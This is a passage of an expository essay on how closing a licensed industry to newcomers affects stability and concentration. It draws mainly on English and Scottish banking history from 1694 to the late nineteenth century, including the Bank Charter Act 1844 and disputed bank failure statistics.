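# Closing a licensed industry to new entrants: effects on stability and concentration

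## Open and closed licences, and the dispute about closing them

A closed licence is a permit to carry on a trade, which the state has stopped issuing to newcomers or issues only up to a fixed number. Firms that already hold the licence, called incumbents, can keep operating, but anyone else has to buy an incumbent or stay out. Governments usually say they close licences for stability, because a crowded trade attracts weak firms and weak firms fail. Critics reply that the main effect is to make the incumbents richer and harder to dislodge. Most of the evidence comes from banking and goes back three centuries. The question came up again in 2023, when executives at OpenAI and Microsoft proposed licences for developers of the most capable AI models.

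### Ways of keeping newcomers out

A licensed privilege is an activity that is unlawful without the state's permission. In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, traces the idea to the 1217 revision of Magna Carta, which required a licence for transfers of crown land, and to an English act of 1552 that required one for alehouses. Every licence excludes somebody, and the number of people it excludes depends on how the state issues it.

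The state can fix the number of licensees. It can instead offer an open licence, which it grants to everyone who meets a condition, such as a minimum capital or a safety standard, however much that costs. Or it can leave the decision to officials, who may refuse an applicant on vague grounds or take years to reply. In *Competition assessment guidelines*, the Competition and Markets Authority (2023) tells British policymakers to look separately at licensing schemes with a fixed limit on suppliers, schemes that work through quality standards, and rules that raise newcomers' costs relative to existing firms' costs.

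The European Union's banking law is a good example of an open licence. According to *General requirements for access to the activity of credit institutions* (2015), nobody may take deposits from the public without authorisation, but member states may not make an application depend on whether the market needs another bank. An applicant normally needs €5 million of initial capital, at least two people directing the business, and shareholders whom the authority finds suitable. The suitability test leaves room for discretion, so the law also sets deadlines. The authority must give reasons for a refusal within six months of receiving a complete application, and must in any event decide within twelve months of receiving the application. Without deadlines, and with a test of market need, a regulator could stop admitting new banks without announcing it.

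A costly entry condition raises the limit that new entry places on incumbents' profits, while a cap on the number of firms removes it. Suppose a condition costs each new firm £100,000 a year and incumbents are exempt. Incumbents can then earn about £100,000 a year above the normal return before a newcomer finds it worthwhile to enter. Under a cap, nobody may enter however high profits go. Economists call profit above what is needed to keep a firm in the business *rent*. Whatever protects that profit from new firms is an *entry barrier*, although economists dispute the exact definition.

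The incumbents in this example escaped the cost. Lawyers and economists call this grandfathering, where existing firms keep a right or escape a duty on terms that newcomers cannot get. *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) describes the environmental form, in which units built before a certain date are exempt from a new rule or face a weaker one. Stavins notes that policymakers have long found the practice attractive, partly for reasons of efficiency and fairness. These reasons have some merit, since a firm that invested under the old rules could not have planned for the new ones. In a small example from European banking law, banks that existed on 15 December 1979 may, if their state agrees, continue without the separate capital that every later applicant must have. If the exemption is large enough, a formally open licence can work much like a closed one.

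### How a bank of issue earned money, and how a run broke it

Much of the historical record concerns banks of issue, which the law allowed to issue their own paper notes. Each note was a promise to pay the bearer in coin on demand. An invented example shows why the right to issue notes was valuable.

The partners of a new bank put in £20,000 in gold coin. Merchants bring them bills, which are written promises by the merchants' customers to pay in, say, three months. The bank buys £100,000 of these bills with its own notes, at a discount equal to about 5 per cent a year. The merchants spend the notes, which then pass from hand to hand. The bank earns about £5,000 a year, before paying for clerks and printing and covering bad debts. If the partners had lent only their own coin, they would have earned £1,000. The other £4,000 comes from the people who hold the notes, because they are lending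 to the bank without interest.

A bank earns income from its notes only while they stay in circulation. Shopkeepers deposit them at rival banks, which have good reason to send them back and ask for coin. Duncan and Nolan (2023), in *Adam Smith and the Bankers*, describe how this worked in Scotland, where reputable banks accepted one another's notes at face value and, by 1774, a regular exchange in Edinburgh was sorting and returning them. A bank that issued more notes than the public wanted to hold would soon get the surplus back. The check was imperfect because the exchange had no clear rules on overissue, and the banks quarrelled about it until the 1840s.

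A run occurs when holders return their notes all at once. Suppose a rumour spreads that some of the bank's bills are bad. Paying the first £20,000 of notes uses up the bank's coin. It still owes £80,000 and owns £100,000 of bills, but these fall due over the coming months, so it must sell them to pay the remaining noteholders today. If buyers offer 85 per cent of face value, it raises £85,000 and survives. At 75 per cent it raises £75,000 and fails, although its assets exceeded its debts by £20,000 that morning. Where the partners had unlimited liability, noteholders could pursue them for the rest, but that took time. So even a holder who believes the bank is sound has reason to redeem notes early, in case the others run.

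A closed licence lets existing banks keep the £4,000, because no new bank may issue notes. Under an open licence, the profit attracts new banks, whose notes displace existing notes until most of the extra income has gone into branches, clerks and better terms for customers.

### Two meanings of stability

Bank runs spread because people who have just lost money on one bank's notes examine the next bank's more closely, and because banks that lent to the failed one lose money too. The collapse of the short-lived Ayr Bank in 1772 shaped Adam Smith's views on banking. More than twenty private banks may have been operating in Edinburgh at the time, and according to Duncan and Nolan, only four remained afterwards.

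"Stability" can therefore mean few failures of single firms or few crises of the whole industry, and a policy can improve one while worsening the other. An imaginary country with open licences has twenty equal banks. Each year for ten years, two of them fail, a tenth of the country's notes go bad, and two new banks replace them. A second imaginary country, with closed licences, has four equal banks, all of which have lent heavily to railways. None fails for nine years, but in the tenth, railway shares collapse and three of the banks fail. Over the decade, the closed country has fewer failures than the open one (three against twenty) and a lower average annual failure rate (7.5 per cent against 10 per cent). But only the closed country has a crisis, in which three-quarters of its notes go bad within a year.

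The opposite result is just as possible. If reckless newcomers set off the panics, as the Ayr Bank did, keeping them out may reduce crises as well as failures. Anyone who claims that closure "makes banking safer" should state which kind of safety they mean.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in per cent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, for which the HHI is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000.

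For firms of equal size, the index is 10,000 divided by the number of firms. Nineteen equal firms give about 526, ten give 1,000 and three give about 3,333. American merger authorities regard a market as moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and as highly concentrated above 1,800. These thresholds come from 2023 guidelines, which the Federal Trade Commission has since confirmed under a new chairman.

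The number of licences alone is a poor guide to concentration in a licensed industry. If one of ten firms has 55 per cent of the market and the other nine have 5 per cent each, the concentration index is 3,250, nearly as high as for three equal firms. Measured concentration also depends on the area chosen. A country may have nineteen banks and a low national index while most of its towns have only one branch.

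Closing an industry to new licensees also means that the number of firms can stay the same or fall but cannot rise, even if no one behaves badly. No new firm can replace one that fails or merges with another licensee, as one could if entry were open. How fast the number falls depends on how strong the motives for merging are, and those may have nothing to do with the licence.

### The case for closing the list, and the case against

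People who defend closure point out that a bank's owners are tempted to gamble because depositors and noteholders bear part of the cost if it fails. *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (Liberty Street Economics, 2019) explains that having something to lose restrains them. A bank that can expect good profits for many years will not readily stake them on a risky loan. Economists call the present value of these future profits the bank's charter value, and competition reduces it. On this view, newcomers increase the risk, partly because they have no such profits to protect yet and partly because the threat of their arrival pushes existing banks to lend more, and to worse borrowers, to defend their position.

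Opponents of closing licences argue that protected firms charge more and try less hard. Higher prices may even undermine the stability that closing the industry is meant to protect, because borrowers who pay more interest are more likely to default. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2018) reports that Berger and Hannan (1998) found fewer failures in monopolistic banking markets, but that they attributed this to a lack of market discipline, which made the banking system less efficient overall. On that reading, the failure rate is low partly because badly run banks survive.

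Licensing may also give incumbents political power. Wheeler's Brookings commentary draws on his years at the FCC, which administers more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. Broadcast licences originally carried duties, including fairness and a diversity of voices, and he recounts how the industry got these weakened or removed. In his account, the licences gave broadcasters economic power, which they turned into political power and used for their own benefit. This is one official's testimony, and it does not compare broadcasting with an unlicensed industry. Spectrum is also a special case, since two stations cannot usefully share a frequency and some limit on numbers is unavoidable. But the mechanism is plausible wherever a licence is valuable and a legislature can extend it.

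Incumbents may like a costly open licence for the same reason. *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent*, from the R Street Institute, an advocacy group wary of regulation, points out that compliance is largely a fixed cost. A £1 million compliance department takes 1 per cent of the revenue of a firm that sells £100 million a year and half the revenue of one that sells £2 million. An incumbent's request for regulation is weak evidence for or against the regulation. When small rivals began to issue notes in eighteenth-century Scotland, the two big Edinburgh banks wanted the law to stop them and argued that this would protect the currency. Duncan and Nolan suppose that the banks' motives were mixed, which seems right. Even Smith, who favoured free entry into banking, wanted legal limits on what banks could do.

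The case for closing a licensed industry is mostly about failures, and the case against is mostly about prices, effort and power. The two are compatible because a single policy can affect all of these at once. In *Bank Deregulation, Competition and Economic Growth*, Ager and Spargoli (2013) found that American states that opened banking to new entrants between 1837 and 1863 got more banks, more bank failures and higher output per head. Anyone who wants to close or open an industry therefore has to say how much stability is worth giving up for the benefits of open entry, or the reverse.

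### What would count as evidence

Banking has the longest record on this question because states began to license it early, changed the rules often and had different rules in force at the same time. England restricted its banks of issue for more than a century while Scotland, under the same parliament, did not. Banks are also well documented, since their failures are public and dated, and many governments made them publish accounts. For the United States alone, Liberty Street Economics describes a collection of more than 110,000 annual balance sheets from over 7,000 national banks between 1867 and 1904.

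Even a long record can mislead about the effects of closing entry. Scotland had 31 banks of issue in 1825 and 19 in 1845, so the number was falling well before Parliament ended free entry there in 1844 and 1845, and whatever caused the earlier decline may have caused some of the later one. Better transport, cheaper branches or a slump can produce mergers and failures without any change in the licence. Comparisons between places can also mislead, because a booming town attracts new banks and also borrows more, and the banks did not necessarily cause the borrowing. In American research on the lifting of limits on bank branches, the effect of entry is hard to isolate because branches brought new competitors to a town but also let banks spread their risks and set off a wave of mergers.

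An ideal test would close some of many similar markets at random, leave the rules for incumbents unchanged, and count entrants, mergers, single failures and crises separately. Carlson and colleagues found something close to this in nineteenth-century America. The minimum capital for founding a national bank was twice as high in towns with more than 6,000 inhabitants as in smaller ones. When a new census put a town just over that threshold, the higher requirement applied only to new banks, so any change in incumbents' behaviour had to come from the weaker threat of entry. Over the next ten years, these towns gained about 0.25 to 0.3 fewer new national banks than towns just under the threshold. Their incumbents lent less, and their failure rate was around 5 percentage points lower, a large difference given an average of 4 per cent. Incumbents also slowed their lending where the number of banks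 had not changed, which suggests that the possibility of entry matters separately from concentration.

This is strong evidence about single failures, but it concerns a licence that was more expensive yet still open, since a newcomer with enough money could get in. Comparing towns on either side of the line also cannot show whether easier entry made a national panic more likely, because the panic hits both groups. Answering that question requires comparing whole countries or long periods, where other causes are much harder to rule out.

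## England's banking monopoly and Scotland's open entry before 1844

From 1707 England and Scotland shared a parliament but had different banking laws, and according to Kroszner's *Free Banking* (1995), they faced much the same economic shocks. English law protected the Bank of England from large rivals, while in Scotland almost anyone could open a bank of any size and issue notes. Neither country closed banking to new entrants in these years, since a newcomer could start a note-issuing bank in either, but English law limited how large that bank could become.

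### The six-partner rule

The Bank of England began in 1694 with a war loan to the government. In 1697 Parliament resolved to charter no other bank while the Bank of England existed. In 1708 the Bank took on more government debt, and in return Parliament forbade any other English partnership of more than six people to borrow on notes payable on demand or within six months. The economist Lawrence White tells this history in a chapter of *The Experience of Free Banking* (Dowd, 2023). Duncan and Nolan note that the Bank of England was the only bank in England with more than six partners until 1826.

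The rule did not limit the number of rivals, and the Bank left much of the market unserved. Its smallest note was £20 until 1759, too large for everyday use, and it had no branches before 1826. Small local firms known as country banks supplied notes to the rest of England. Anyone could get a licence to issue notes by paying a duty, and by 1814 there were 940 licences.

A hypothetical example shows why these banks were fragile. Three partners in a cotton town put £10,000 into a bank, borrow £100,000 from noteholders and depositors, and lend the whole £110,000 locally. The mills fail and a quarter of the loans go bad. The £27,500 loss wipes out the capital and leaves the bank £17,500 short. The partners sell everything else they own for £15,000, and the creditors lose the remaining £2,500. A bank with a hundred partners, £100,000 of capital and £1.1 million of loans spread evenly across ten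 towns could lose the same £27,500 in the cotton town and remain solvent without drawing on its partners' private property.

Small banks could seldom rescue each other in a run, and the Bank of England considered them unattractive borrowers. Each failure made the public quicker to run on the next bank. In an open industry, larger and safer banks would have taken customers from the weak ones, but the six-partner rule prevented anyone from founding them, so only another small bank could replace a country bank that failed. Sir Henry Parnell complained in 1833 that "every cobbler and cheesemonger" could open a bank because the law kept out wealthy banks. In the far north of England, where Scottish notes also circulated, people preferred them to local notes. Petitioners from Cumberland and Westmorland told Parliament in 1826 that, with one exception, they had lost nothing on Scottish notes in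 fifty years, while local bank failures had ruined many people.

The six-partner rule may not have been the main reason English banks stayed small. Of the 552 English banks of issue in May 1822, 375 had three partners or fewer and only 26 had the full six. Duncan and Nolan report an argument by Acheson and colleagues, and by Turner, that the main constraint was English partnership law. Partners could not easily sell their shares or leave the running of the bank to managers, and each could obstruct the others. Scottish law made it easier to sell shares and delegate management, and the average Scottish provincial bank had more than 43 partners.

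This objection is serious, but the low number of partners does not prove that the limit was harmless. Expanding from three partners to six would add little capital and make disputes more likely, while expanding to three hundred might have been worth the trouble but was illegal. The later reform does not isolate the limit's effect because it also made shares easier to transfer.

### The panic of 1825 and the reforms

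In one month of 1825, 73 English banks stopped payment, and only ten of them ever resumed. One member of Parliament said that 700 or 800 country banks, nearly the whole industry, had asked the Bank of England for help. The Bank almost ran out of gold. Officially, 80 country bankers went bankrupt in 1825 and 1826, about a tenth of all licensed issuers. The historian Henry Macleod thought the true number of failures was about four times as high, since many banks settled privately with their creditors. White's chapter attributes the crash to the Bank of England's own policy. If that is right, the law weakened the banks that had to absorb a shock caused by the bank it protected.

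Parliament responded by copying part of the Scottish system. The Act of 1826 let banks that issued notes have any number of partners if they were more than 65 miles from London. Their shareholders still had unlimited liability, and the Bank of England kept its monopoly of notes in the capital. The Act also encouraged the Bank to open branches. In 1833 Parliament eased entry further, but it also let country banks redeem their notes in Bank of England notes instead of coin. These changes removed some of the Bank's protection from large rivals but made its notes a reserve for the whole country.

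More than 200 new banks opened in 1835 and 1836. The panic of 1837 then brought heavy losses and failures, partly because the new banks had not learned how much coin to keep. Opening the industry did not quickly make English banking as stable as Scotland's. Scottish banks had also needed time to learn. The Bank of Scotland had stopped payment three times by 1728, and a bank in Aberdeen closed in 1753 after issuing more notes than it could redeem.

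### How open entry worked in Scotland

The Bank of Scotland opened in 1695 with a 21-year monopoly, which it did not try to renew. Its first real competitor, the Royal Bank of Scotland, arrived in 1727. The older bank's dividends averaged 15.5 per cent a year from 1696 to 1728 and 5 per cent from 1729 to 1743. This fall is roughly what one would expect if competition had eliminated the bank's excess profits.

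The two banks fought by collecting each other's notes and presenting them in bulk for coin. In 1728 the Bank of Scotland ran short of coin and suspended payment for eight months. Kroszner argues that the danger of such attacks forced banks to keep reasonable reserves. The danger also led the Bank of Scotland to print an "option clause" on its notes, which let it pay £1 at once or £1 and sixpence after six months. During a run, the delay would give a bank time to collect on its bills instead of selling them at a heavy discount. The extra sixpence amounted to interest of about 5 per cent a year.

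Competition benefited customers too. The Royal Bank introduced an early form of overdraft in 1728, and the Bank of Scotland began to pay interest on deposits. When two Glasgow banks started issuing notes around 1750, the two Edinburgh banks stopped trying to undermine each other and cut off credit to anyone who circulated the Glasgow notes. In 1756 the Glasgow banks proposed dividing the country between the Glasgow and Edinburgh banks, but the four could not agree on terms. Parliament also did not give the Edinburgh banks the sole right to issue notes.

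The Edinburgh note exchange also grew out of private bargains. The two big banks agreed in 1751 to accept each other's notes, and banks in Aberdeen and Perth did the same in 1768. The Ayr Bank soon extended the practice to a weekly exchange among many provincial banks. Each bank gained because merchants in more places would hold its notes, but it had to redeem its surplus notes every week in coin or bills on London. The Aberdeen Banking Company at first refused to join because it expected its notes to stay in circulation longer without an exchange.

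Scottish banks could also open branches cheaply. A branch could keep its bank's unissued notes in the till and needed little coin, so it tied up hardly any money that could have earned interest. Scotland had 19 banks of issue with 363 branches by 1845, or one office for every 6,600 people, compared with one for every 9,405 in England. A bank with branches in many towns could survive the collapse of one local trade.

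Open entry did not keep the number of banks high. Of the 109 banks that had entered by 1845, 36 had failed or wound up, 30 had merged, 11 had retired and 12 had disappeared for unrecorded reasons. Even so, nine of the 19 surviving banks of issue had opened since 1830. The three oldest banks at first held most of the country's banking assets, but by 1845 they had only about 30 per cent of the note circulation. The concentration index for that circulation, calculated from the figures in White's chapter, was about 855, below the range that American merger authorities now call moderately concentrated.

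### The Ayr Bank and Adam Smith's conclusion

The Ayr Bank lasted from 1769 to 1772, and its failure showed that the note exchange could limit a bank's notes without limiting its total debts. Other banks quickly returned its surplus notes through the exchange, but the Ayr Bank paid for them by borrowing in London and kept lending. When it closed, it owed £220,000 on notes, £300,000 to depositors and £600,000 on drafts drawn on London.

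The bank collapsed after its London agent failed and London brokers refused its bills. Its 241 shareholders lost about two-thirds of a million pounds, and its creditors recovered everything. The Bank of Scotland and the Royal Bank announced that they would accept the failed bank's notes, which calmed the public and attracted customers to both banks. *Legislating Instability* (Goodspeed, 2016) finds that the shareholders' unlimited liability softened the effect of the crisis on the rest of the economy.

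Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* four years later. Duncan and Nolan describe him as wanting many competing banks, with many shareholders, unlimited liability and the right to issue notes. The legal limits he favoured were bans on notes under £5 and on the option clause, and a ceiling on interest rates. *Upon Daedalian Wings of Paper Money* (Rockoff 2009) attributes Smith's support for such limits largely to the shocks that hit Scottish banks while he was writing. He worried that small notes went to people who could least afford a loss, and that fear could spread from one bank's notes to another's.

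None of Smith's rules fixed the number of banks, but some made entry harder. In 1765 Parliament banned the option clause in Scotland and set a minimum note of £1. Soon afterwards, five small issuers in Perth merged into a single bank. Smith would have preferred a higher minimum, which would probably have excluded more people. His system was therefore open to anyone who could meet its conditions. Some later economists think he misjudged the small notes, which Scots used because they were short of silver coin.

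### Counting the failures

White's chapter compares bankruptcies in the two countries from 1809 to 1830. England had an average of 782 licensed issuers, and 18.1 per thousand failed each year. The chapter gives the Scottish rate as 7.8 per thousand, although the seven failures in its yearly figures imply about 8.8. Both are less than half the English rate. The English rate is probably too low, because a bank with several offices needed several licences and so was counted as more than one issuer.

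Seven is a very small number of failures. In the panic years of 1825 and 1826, about 10 per cent of English issuers failed, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of Scottish banks. Two Scottish banks failed in those years, and a third failure would have raised the Scottish rate above 8 per cent.

Larry Sechrest, an economist who favours free banking but doubts that Scotland had it, started the count of Scottish bank failures in 1772. In *White's Free-Banking Thesis* (Sechrest, 1988), he calculated a Scottish rate of 13.28 failures per thousand and found no statistically significant difference from England. His English figures still covered only 1809 to 1830. In a later exchange, White's *Free Banking in Scotland* extended the Scottish series back to 1716 and used an English rate that Sechrest had calculated from more years.

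| Count | Scottish failures per thousand banks a year | English failures per thousand banks a year |
|---|---|---|
| White's chapter in Dowd | 7.8, or 8.8 from its yearly entries (1809–30) | 18.1 (1809–30) |
| Sechrest | 13.28 (1772–1830) | 18.1 (1809–30) |
| White's reply | 7.29 (1716–1830) | 14.90 (1800–30 and six earlier years) |

The starting date matters so much because of the bank failures in 1772. Sechrest's second article, *Free Banking in Scotland* (Sechrest, 1991), gives a Scottish failure rate of 451.6 per thousand for that year, which matches 14 failures among 31 banks. Spread over the 59 years to 1830, that year adds about 7.7 per thousand to the average, more than half of Sechrest's total. White's longer series also includes the 56 years before 1772, which reduces that year's effect on the average.

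Scottish banks seem to have failed less often than English ones in ordinary years, but in 1772 Scotland lost nearly half its banks. Most of those that failed were private Edinburgh banks, which issued no notes, so the failures damaged the currency much less than one would expect from their number. England may have had a comparable year in 1793, when estimates of its failures range from 22 to more than 100, out of perhaps 300 or 400 banks. Scotland's low average failure rate is therefore better evidence about isolated failures than about crises.

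### Was Scotland really open?

White's critics argue that the Scottish system was less free and less independent than he claimed. Sechrest contends that small banks kept part of their reserves in the notes of the three chartered banks, which in turn relied on the Bank of England. In 1793 several Scottish banks borrowed £404,000 from the Bank of England, and in 1830 the Royal Bank and the Bank of Scotland arranged credits with it of £500,000 and £200,000. Rothbard, in *The Myth of Free Banking in Scotland*, also held that Scottish credit depended on the Bank of England. Scottish banks commonly redeemed notes in drafts on London and discouraged customers from asking for gold.

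White answers the charge of dependence on London by arguing that each bank held its own coin and that a note payable in a London draft was still redeemable. Sechrest later conceded that this answer was plausible. But some dependence is hard to deny. In the late eighteenth century, six provincial banks for which figures survive mostly held coin worth 10 to 20 per cent of their demand debts. By the early nineteenth century, their ratios had fallen to between 0.5 and 3.2 per cent. White explains the fall partly by saying that coin had become easier to get at short notice, and his account of 1797 suggests that much of this coin would have come from London.

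In February 1797, fear of a French invasion drained the Bank of England's gold, and it stopped paying out coin. The four leading Edinburgh banks met and did the same, because they expected English demand to empty their vaults. This broke the Act of 1765, but nobody seriously challenged them in court. The suspension lasted until 1821, more than halfway through the period White compares, 1809 to 1830. English banks had the same relief, so the comparison is not obviously unfair to either side, but for much of the period it does not test banks that had to redeem every note in gold.

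Shareholders in the three chartered banks also had limited liability, and customs officers had instructions to accept only those banks' notes. White acknowledges these departures from free banking but thinks they did little to weaken competition. By 1845 the three banks ranked first, fourth and seventh by note circulation, and several rivals had as much capital. His argument is strongest for the last decades before 1845. Duncan and Nolan point out that during Smith's lifetime the two big Edinburgh banks dominated the industry despite free entry.

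Unlimited liability may itself have been a barrier to entry. When the Fife Bank failed in 1829, the holder of each £50 share had to pay £5,500. That risk might well have kept rich investors away from new banks. White answers that the unchartered banks kept unlimited liability for about two decades after the law let them drop it, apparently because it reassured customers. Sechrest finds this unconvincing, and his doubt seems justified. Established banks may have been content with a rule that discouraged newcomers, and one cannot tell from their choice how many new banks it deterred.

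### What the English rule got wrong

The Act of 1708 in effect set a maximum size for a new bank, whereas the European banking law described earlier sets a minimum. The Act left England with a single large bank in London and hundreds of competitors in the countryside, most of them too small to withstand a local slump. Free entry for weak banks did little to offset the ban on strong ones. The English record is therefore evidence against protecting an incumbent by limiting the size of its rivals, and it does not support the idea that open entry alone makes an industry fragile.

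It is harder to say how much of Scotland's advantage came from its entry rules. Scottish creditors could seize a bankrupt's land, while English creditors could reach only personal property. Scottish partnerships could have transferable shares, and at least one contemporary attributed the country's milder slumps to its greater dependence on farming. Any of these differences could have made Scottish banks safer even if Scotland had also had the six-partner rule. The comparison also cannot show what happens when new banks of every size are barred, because neither country had done this before Parliament stopped admitting new banks of issue in both in 1844 and 1845.

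## Britain stops licensing new banks of issue, 1844 to 1921

In July 1844, Sir Robert Peel's government barred any more British banks from issuing notes. Peel agreed with the "currency school", economists and bankers who blamed financial crises on banks issuing too many notes. They wanted the quantity of notes to rise and fall with the country's gold, as if people still paid in coin. The rival "banking school" replied that a limit on notes would achieve little, because people would pay by cheque or bill of exchange instead.

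Peel wanted the Bank of England to follow the currency school's rule, but the rule would fail if other banks could fill any gap by issuing their own notes. He had to restrain those banks without turning them against him. According to Ritson (2018), in *Following in Scottish Footsteps*, existing issuers agreed to a ceiling on their notes in return for protection from newcomers.

### The terms of the Act of 1844

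Section 10 of the Bank Charter Act 1844 barred everyone from issuing notes in the United Kingdom except bankers who were lawfully doing so on 6 May 1844. In England and Wales, section 13 limited each bank to an authorised issue, which the tax commissioners set at its average circulation over the twelve weeks before 27 April 1844. A bank whose average circulation over four weeks exceeded this limit forfeited a sum equal to the excess. Under section 12, a bank that went bankrupt, closed or stopped issuing notes could never issue them again.

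This was grandfathering, but it left the incumbents no room to grow. The country banks were authorised to issue a combined £8,631,647, but Ritson reports that they kept only about £6.4 million in circulation in the late 1840s to avoid risking the penalty. Many were still pleased. James Gilbart of the London and Westminster Bank told his fellow bankers that they owed Peel gratitude, since "we are saved from conflicts with reckless competitors".

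Peel intended the protected banks' right to issue notes to be temporary. In 1875 The Spectator reported a speech in which William Gladstone recalled Peel's view that the state should eventually take over all note issue. The Act contained a mechanism for this. The Bank of England could issue £14 million of notes against government debt and other securities, and needed gold or silver for any notes beyond that. When a country bank lost its right to issue, section 5 allowed the government to raise the £14 million limit by up to two-thirds of that bank's authorised issue. If a bank authorised to issue £15,000 failed, the Bank of England could be allowed to issue another £10,000 against securities, but it would need metal to replace the other £5,000.

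Section 9 gave the Treasury the net profit on these additional notes. When a country bank dropped out, the others could not issue more notes, because their own ceilings stayed the same. In an ordinary closed trade, the surviving firms can take over a failed firm's business. The Bank of England could also pay a country bank up to 1 per cent a year to give up its own notes and circulate the Bank's instead.

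### Why merging was expensive in England

Section 14 let banks combine their note issues only if they had merged in the twelve weeks before 27 April 1844. For later mergers, section 16 let two banks combine their issues only if neither had more than six partners, and the merged firm could issue notes only while it too had no more than six. Germany later adopted a similar rule that made issues lapse.

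Suppose a bank with four partners and an authorised note issue of £20,000 wants to merge with a bank that has three partners and an issue of £15,000. The merged firm would have seven partners and lose the right to issue any of the combined £35,000. If one partner retired before the merger, the firm would keep the full amount. If the smaller bank sold to a joint-stock bank with many shareholders, its £15,000 issue would lapse. With interest at 4 per cent, the buyer would forgo interest-free borrowing worth about £600 a year, so it would offer less for the small bank, perhaps too little for the partners to accept.

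The law also restricted where English joint-stock banks of issue could open offices. They could grow in the provinces, but they lost the right to issue notes if they opened an office within 65 miles of London, as George Goschen reminded the House of Commons in 1875 (Hansard).

Ritson argues that these rules delayed the consolidation of English banking by about two decades. He relies on merger counts by the historian Joseph Sykes, who found that 124 English and Welsh banks disappeared in mergers between 1826 and 1844 but only 48 between 1845 and 1863. Sales of private partnerships to joint-stock banks fell most, from 94 to 24. Mergers between joint-stock banks became slightly more common, although there too the absorbed bank lost its right to issue notes. Ritson attributes the difference to notes making up a larger part of a private bank's business.

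The comparison probably overstates the effect of the Act. In the 1830s, 116 new joint-stock banks opened in England and Wales, and buying a private bank was a convenient way to start one. Once that rush was over, sales of private banks would have fallen under any law. But bankers did notice the penalty. The *Bankers' Magazine* complained in 1849 that not one private bank of issue had joined a joint-stock bank since the Act, and that only four private firms had used the permission to merge in pairs. A country banker wrote to the magazine that mergers with larger banks might have saved many small ones in the panic of 1847. If he was right, the rule meant to get rid of country notes also kept weak banks from being bought when they most needed a buyer.

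### The more generous Scottish rules

The ban on new banks of issue already covered Scotland, but Peel dealt with existing Scottish banks separately. The NatWest Group's *Banknotes bill, 1844* explains that the government remembered the uproar in the 1820s over a plan to abolish £1 notes, and that the stability of Scottish banking weakened the case for reform. The *Bank Notes (Scotland) Act 1845* gave each bank an authorised issue equal to its average circulation over the year to 1 May 1845. A bank could issue more if it held coin at its head office to match the excess.

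In 1846 the City of Glasgow Bank had an authorised issue of £72,921 and an average circulation of £119,668, according to an official account in The Gazette. It had to cover the excess of £46,747 with coin, and it held about £58,200. Scottish banks as a whole met the requirement easily at first. According to the same account, they held about £890,000 of gold and had issued about £320,000 of notes above their limits.

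The Scottish banks had to hold more gold as their circulation grew. Easton, in *Banks and Banking*, reports that Scottish notes in circulation had reached £6.9 million by 1895, of which nearly £4.3 million exceeded the authorised amount. Circulation always rose in May and November, when rents fell due, so the banks had gold sent up from the Bank of England and returned it soon after they had filed their figures.

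Section 4 of the Scottish Act allowed merging banks to add their authorised issues together, however many partners or shareholders they had, so a merger did not reduce their combined limit. It seldom let them issue more notes with the same coin either, because two banks that were both above their limits needed exactly as much coin after merging as before. The Scottish Act therefore gave banks little reason to merge or to stay separate, whereas the English Act discouraged mergers.

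Closing the list gave each authorised issue a scarcity value, because anyone who wanted to issue notes in Scotland now had to control a bank that already could. Under the English rules, such a purchase usually ended the acquired bank's right to issue notes.

### From nineteen Scottish banks to ten

Nineteen Scottish banks had the right to issue notes when the list closed. Andrew Kerr, in *History of Banking in Scotland*, counts two failures and seven absorptions, which left ten banks after 1878. Easton also reaches ten but counts three failures and six mergers, treating the Ayrshire Bank as a failure because it had joined the Western Bank before the Western collapsed.

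The Scottish banks' authorised note issues totalled £3,087,209 in 1845 and £2,676,350 after 1878. The whole reduction of £410,859 came from the failures of the City of Glasgow Bank and the Western Bank, whose authorised issue included that of the Ayrshire Bank, which it had absorbed. The other six mergers reduced the number of banks but left the total authorised issue unchanged.

A parliamentary answer in Hansard (1983) lists the original authorised issue of every bank. These figures give the concentration index of about 855 mentioned earlier. Adding each absorbed bank's issue to its buyer's gives the position after 1878.

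| Surviving bank | Banks of issue it had absorbed | Authorised issue (£) |
|---|---|---|
| Union Bank of Scotland | Banking Company in Aberdeen; Perth Banking Company | 454,346 |
| British Linen | None | 438,024 |
| Commercial Bank of Scotland | None | 374,880 |
| Bank of Scotland | Central Bank of Scotland | 343,418 |
| National Bank of Scotland | None | 297,024 |
| Clydesdale Bank | Edinburgh and Glasgow Bank; Eastern Bank of Scotland | 274,321 |
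| Royal Bank of Scotland | Dundee Banking Company | 216,451 |
| North of Scotland Bank | None | 154,319 |
| Town and County Bank | None | 70,133 |
| Caledonian Bank | None | 53,434 |

The index for these ten banks is about 1,255, near the lower end of the moderately concentrated range. The three largest authorised issues' share of the total rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Kerr complained that the authorised amounts no longer matched the banks' actual circulation, but these amounts isolate the effect of mergers and failures because they do not reflect differences in how fast the banks grew.

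The number of Scottish banks was already falling before the list closed, and for a time it fell faster than it did afterwards. According to Hansard, Duncan M'Laren, a Scottish member of Parliament, told the Commons in 1875 that Scotland had had 30 banks in 1841 and 23 in 1843, and now had 11. His figures do not match the official list exactly, but they imply that seven banks disappeared in two years while entry was still open. After the list closed, it took more than two decades for seven banks to be absorbed. So there is little sign that closing the list made Scottish banks merge more often.

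Scottish banking had always lost many of its firms, but after 1844 no new banks replaced those that disappeared. Ritson finds that no new bank appeared in Scotland once the ban was in force.

### How English notes died out

The English right to issue notes lost its importance because customers turned to cheques. A bank could lend by crediting a borrower's account, and the borrower could spend the money by cheque, so the bank did not need to issue notes. According to Ritson's figures, country notes fell from an average of £6.4 million in the late 1840s to £4.7 million in the 1870s. Over the same period, deposits at banks other than the Bank of England rose from £94 million to £339 million. Notes fell from about 6 per cent of what these banks owed the public in notes and deposits to little more than 1 per cent.

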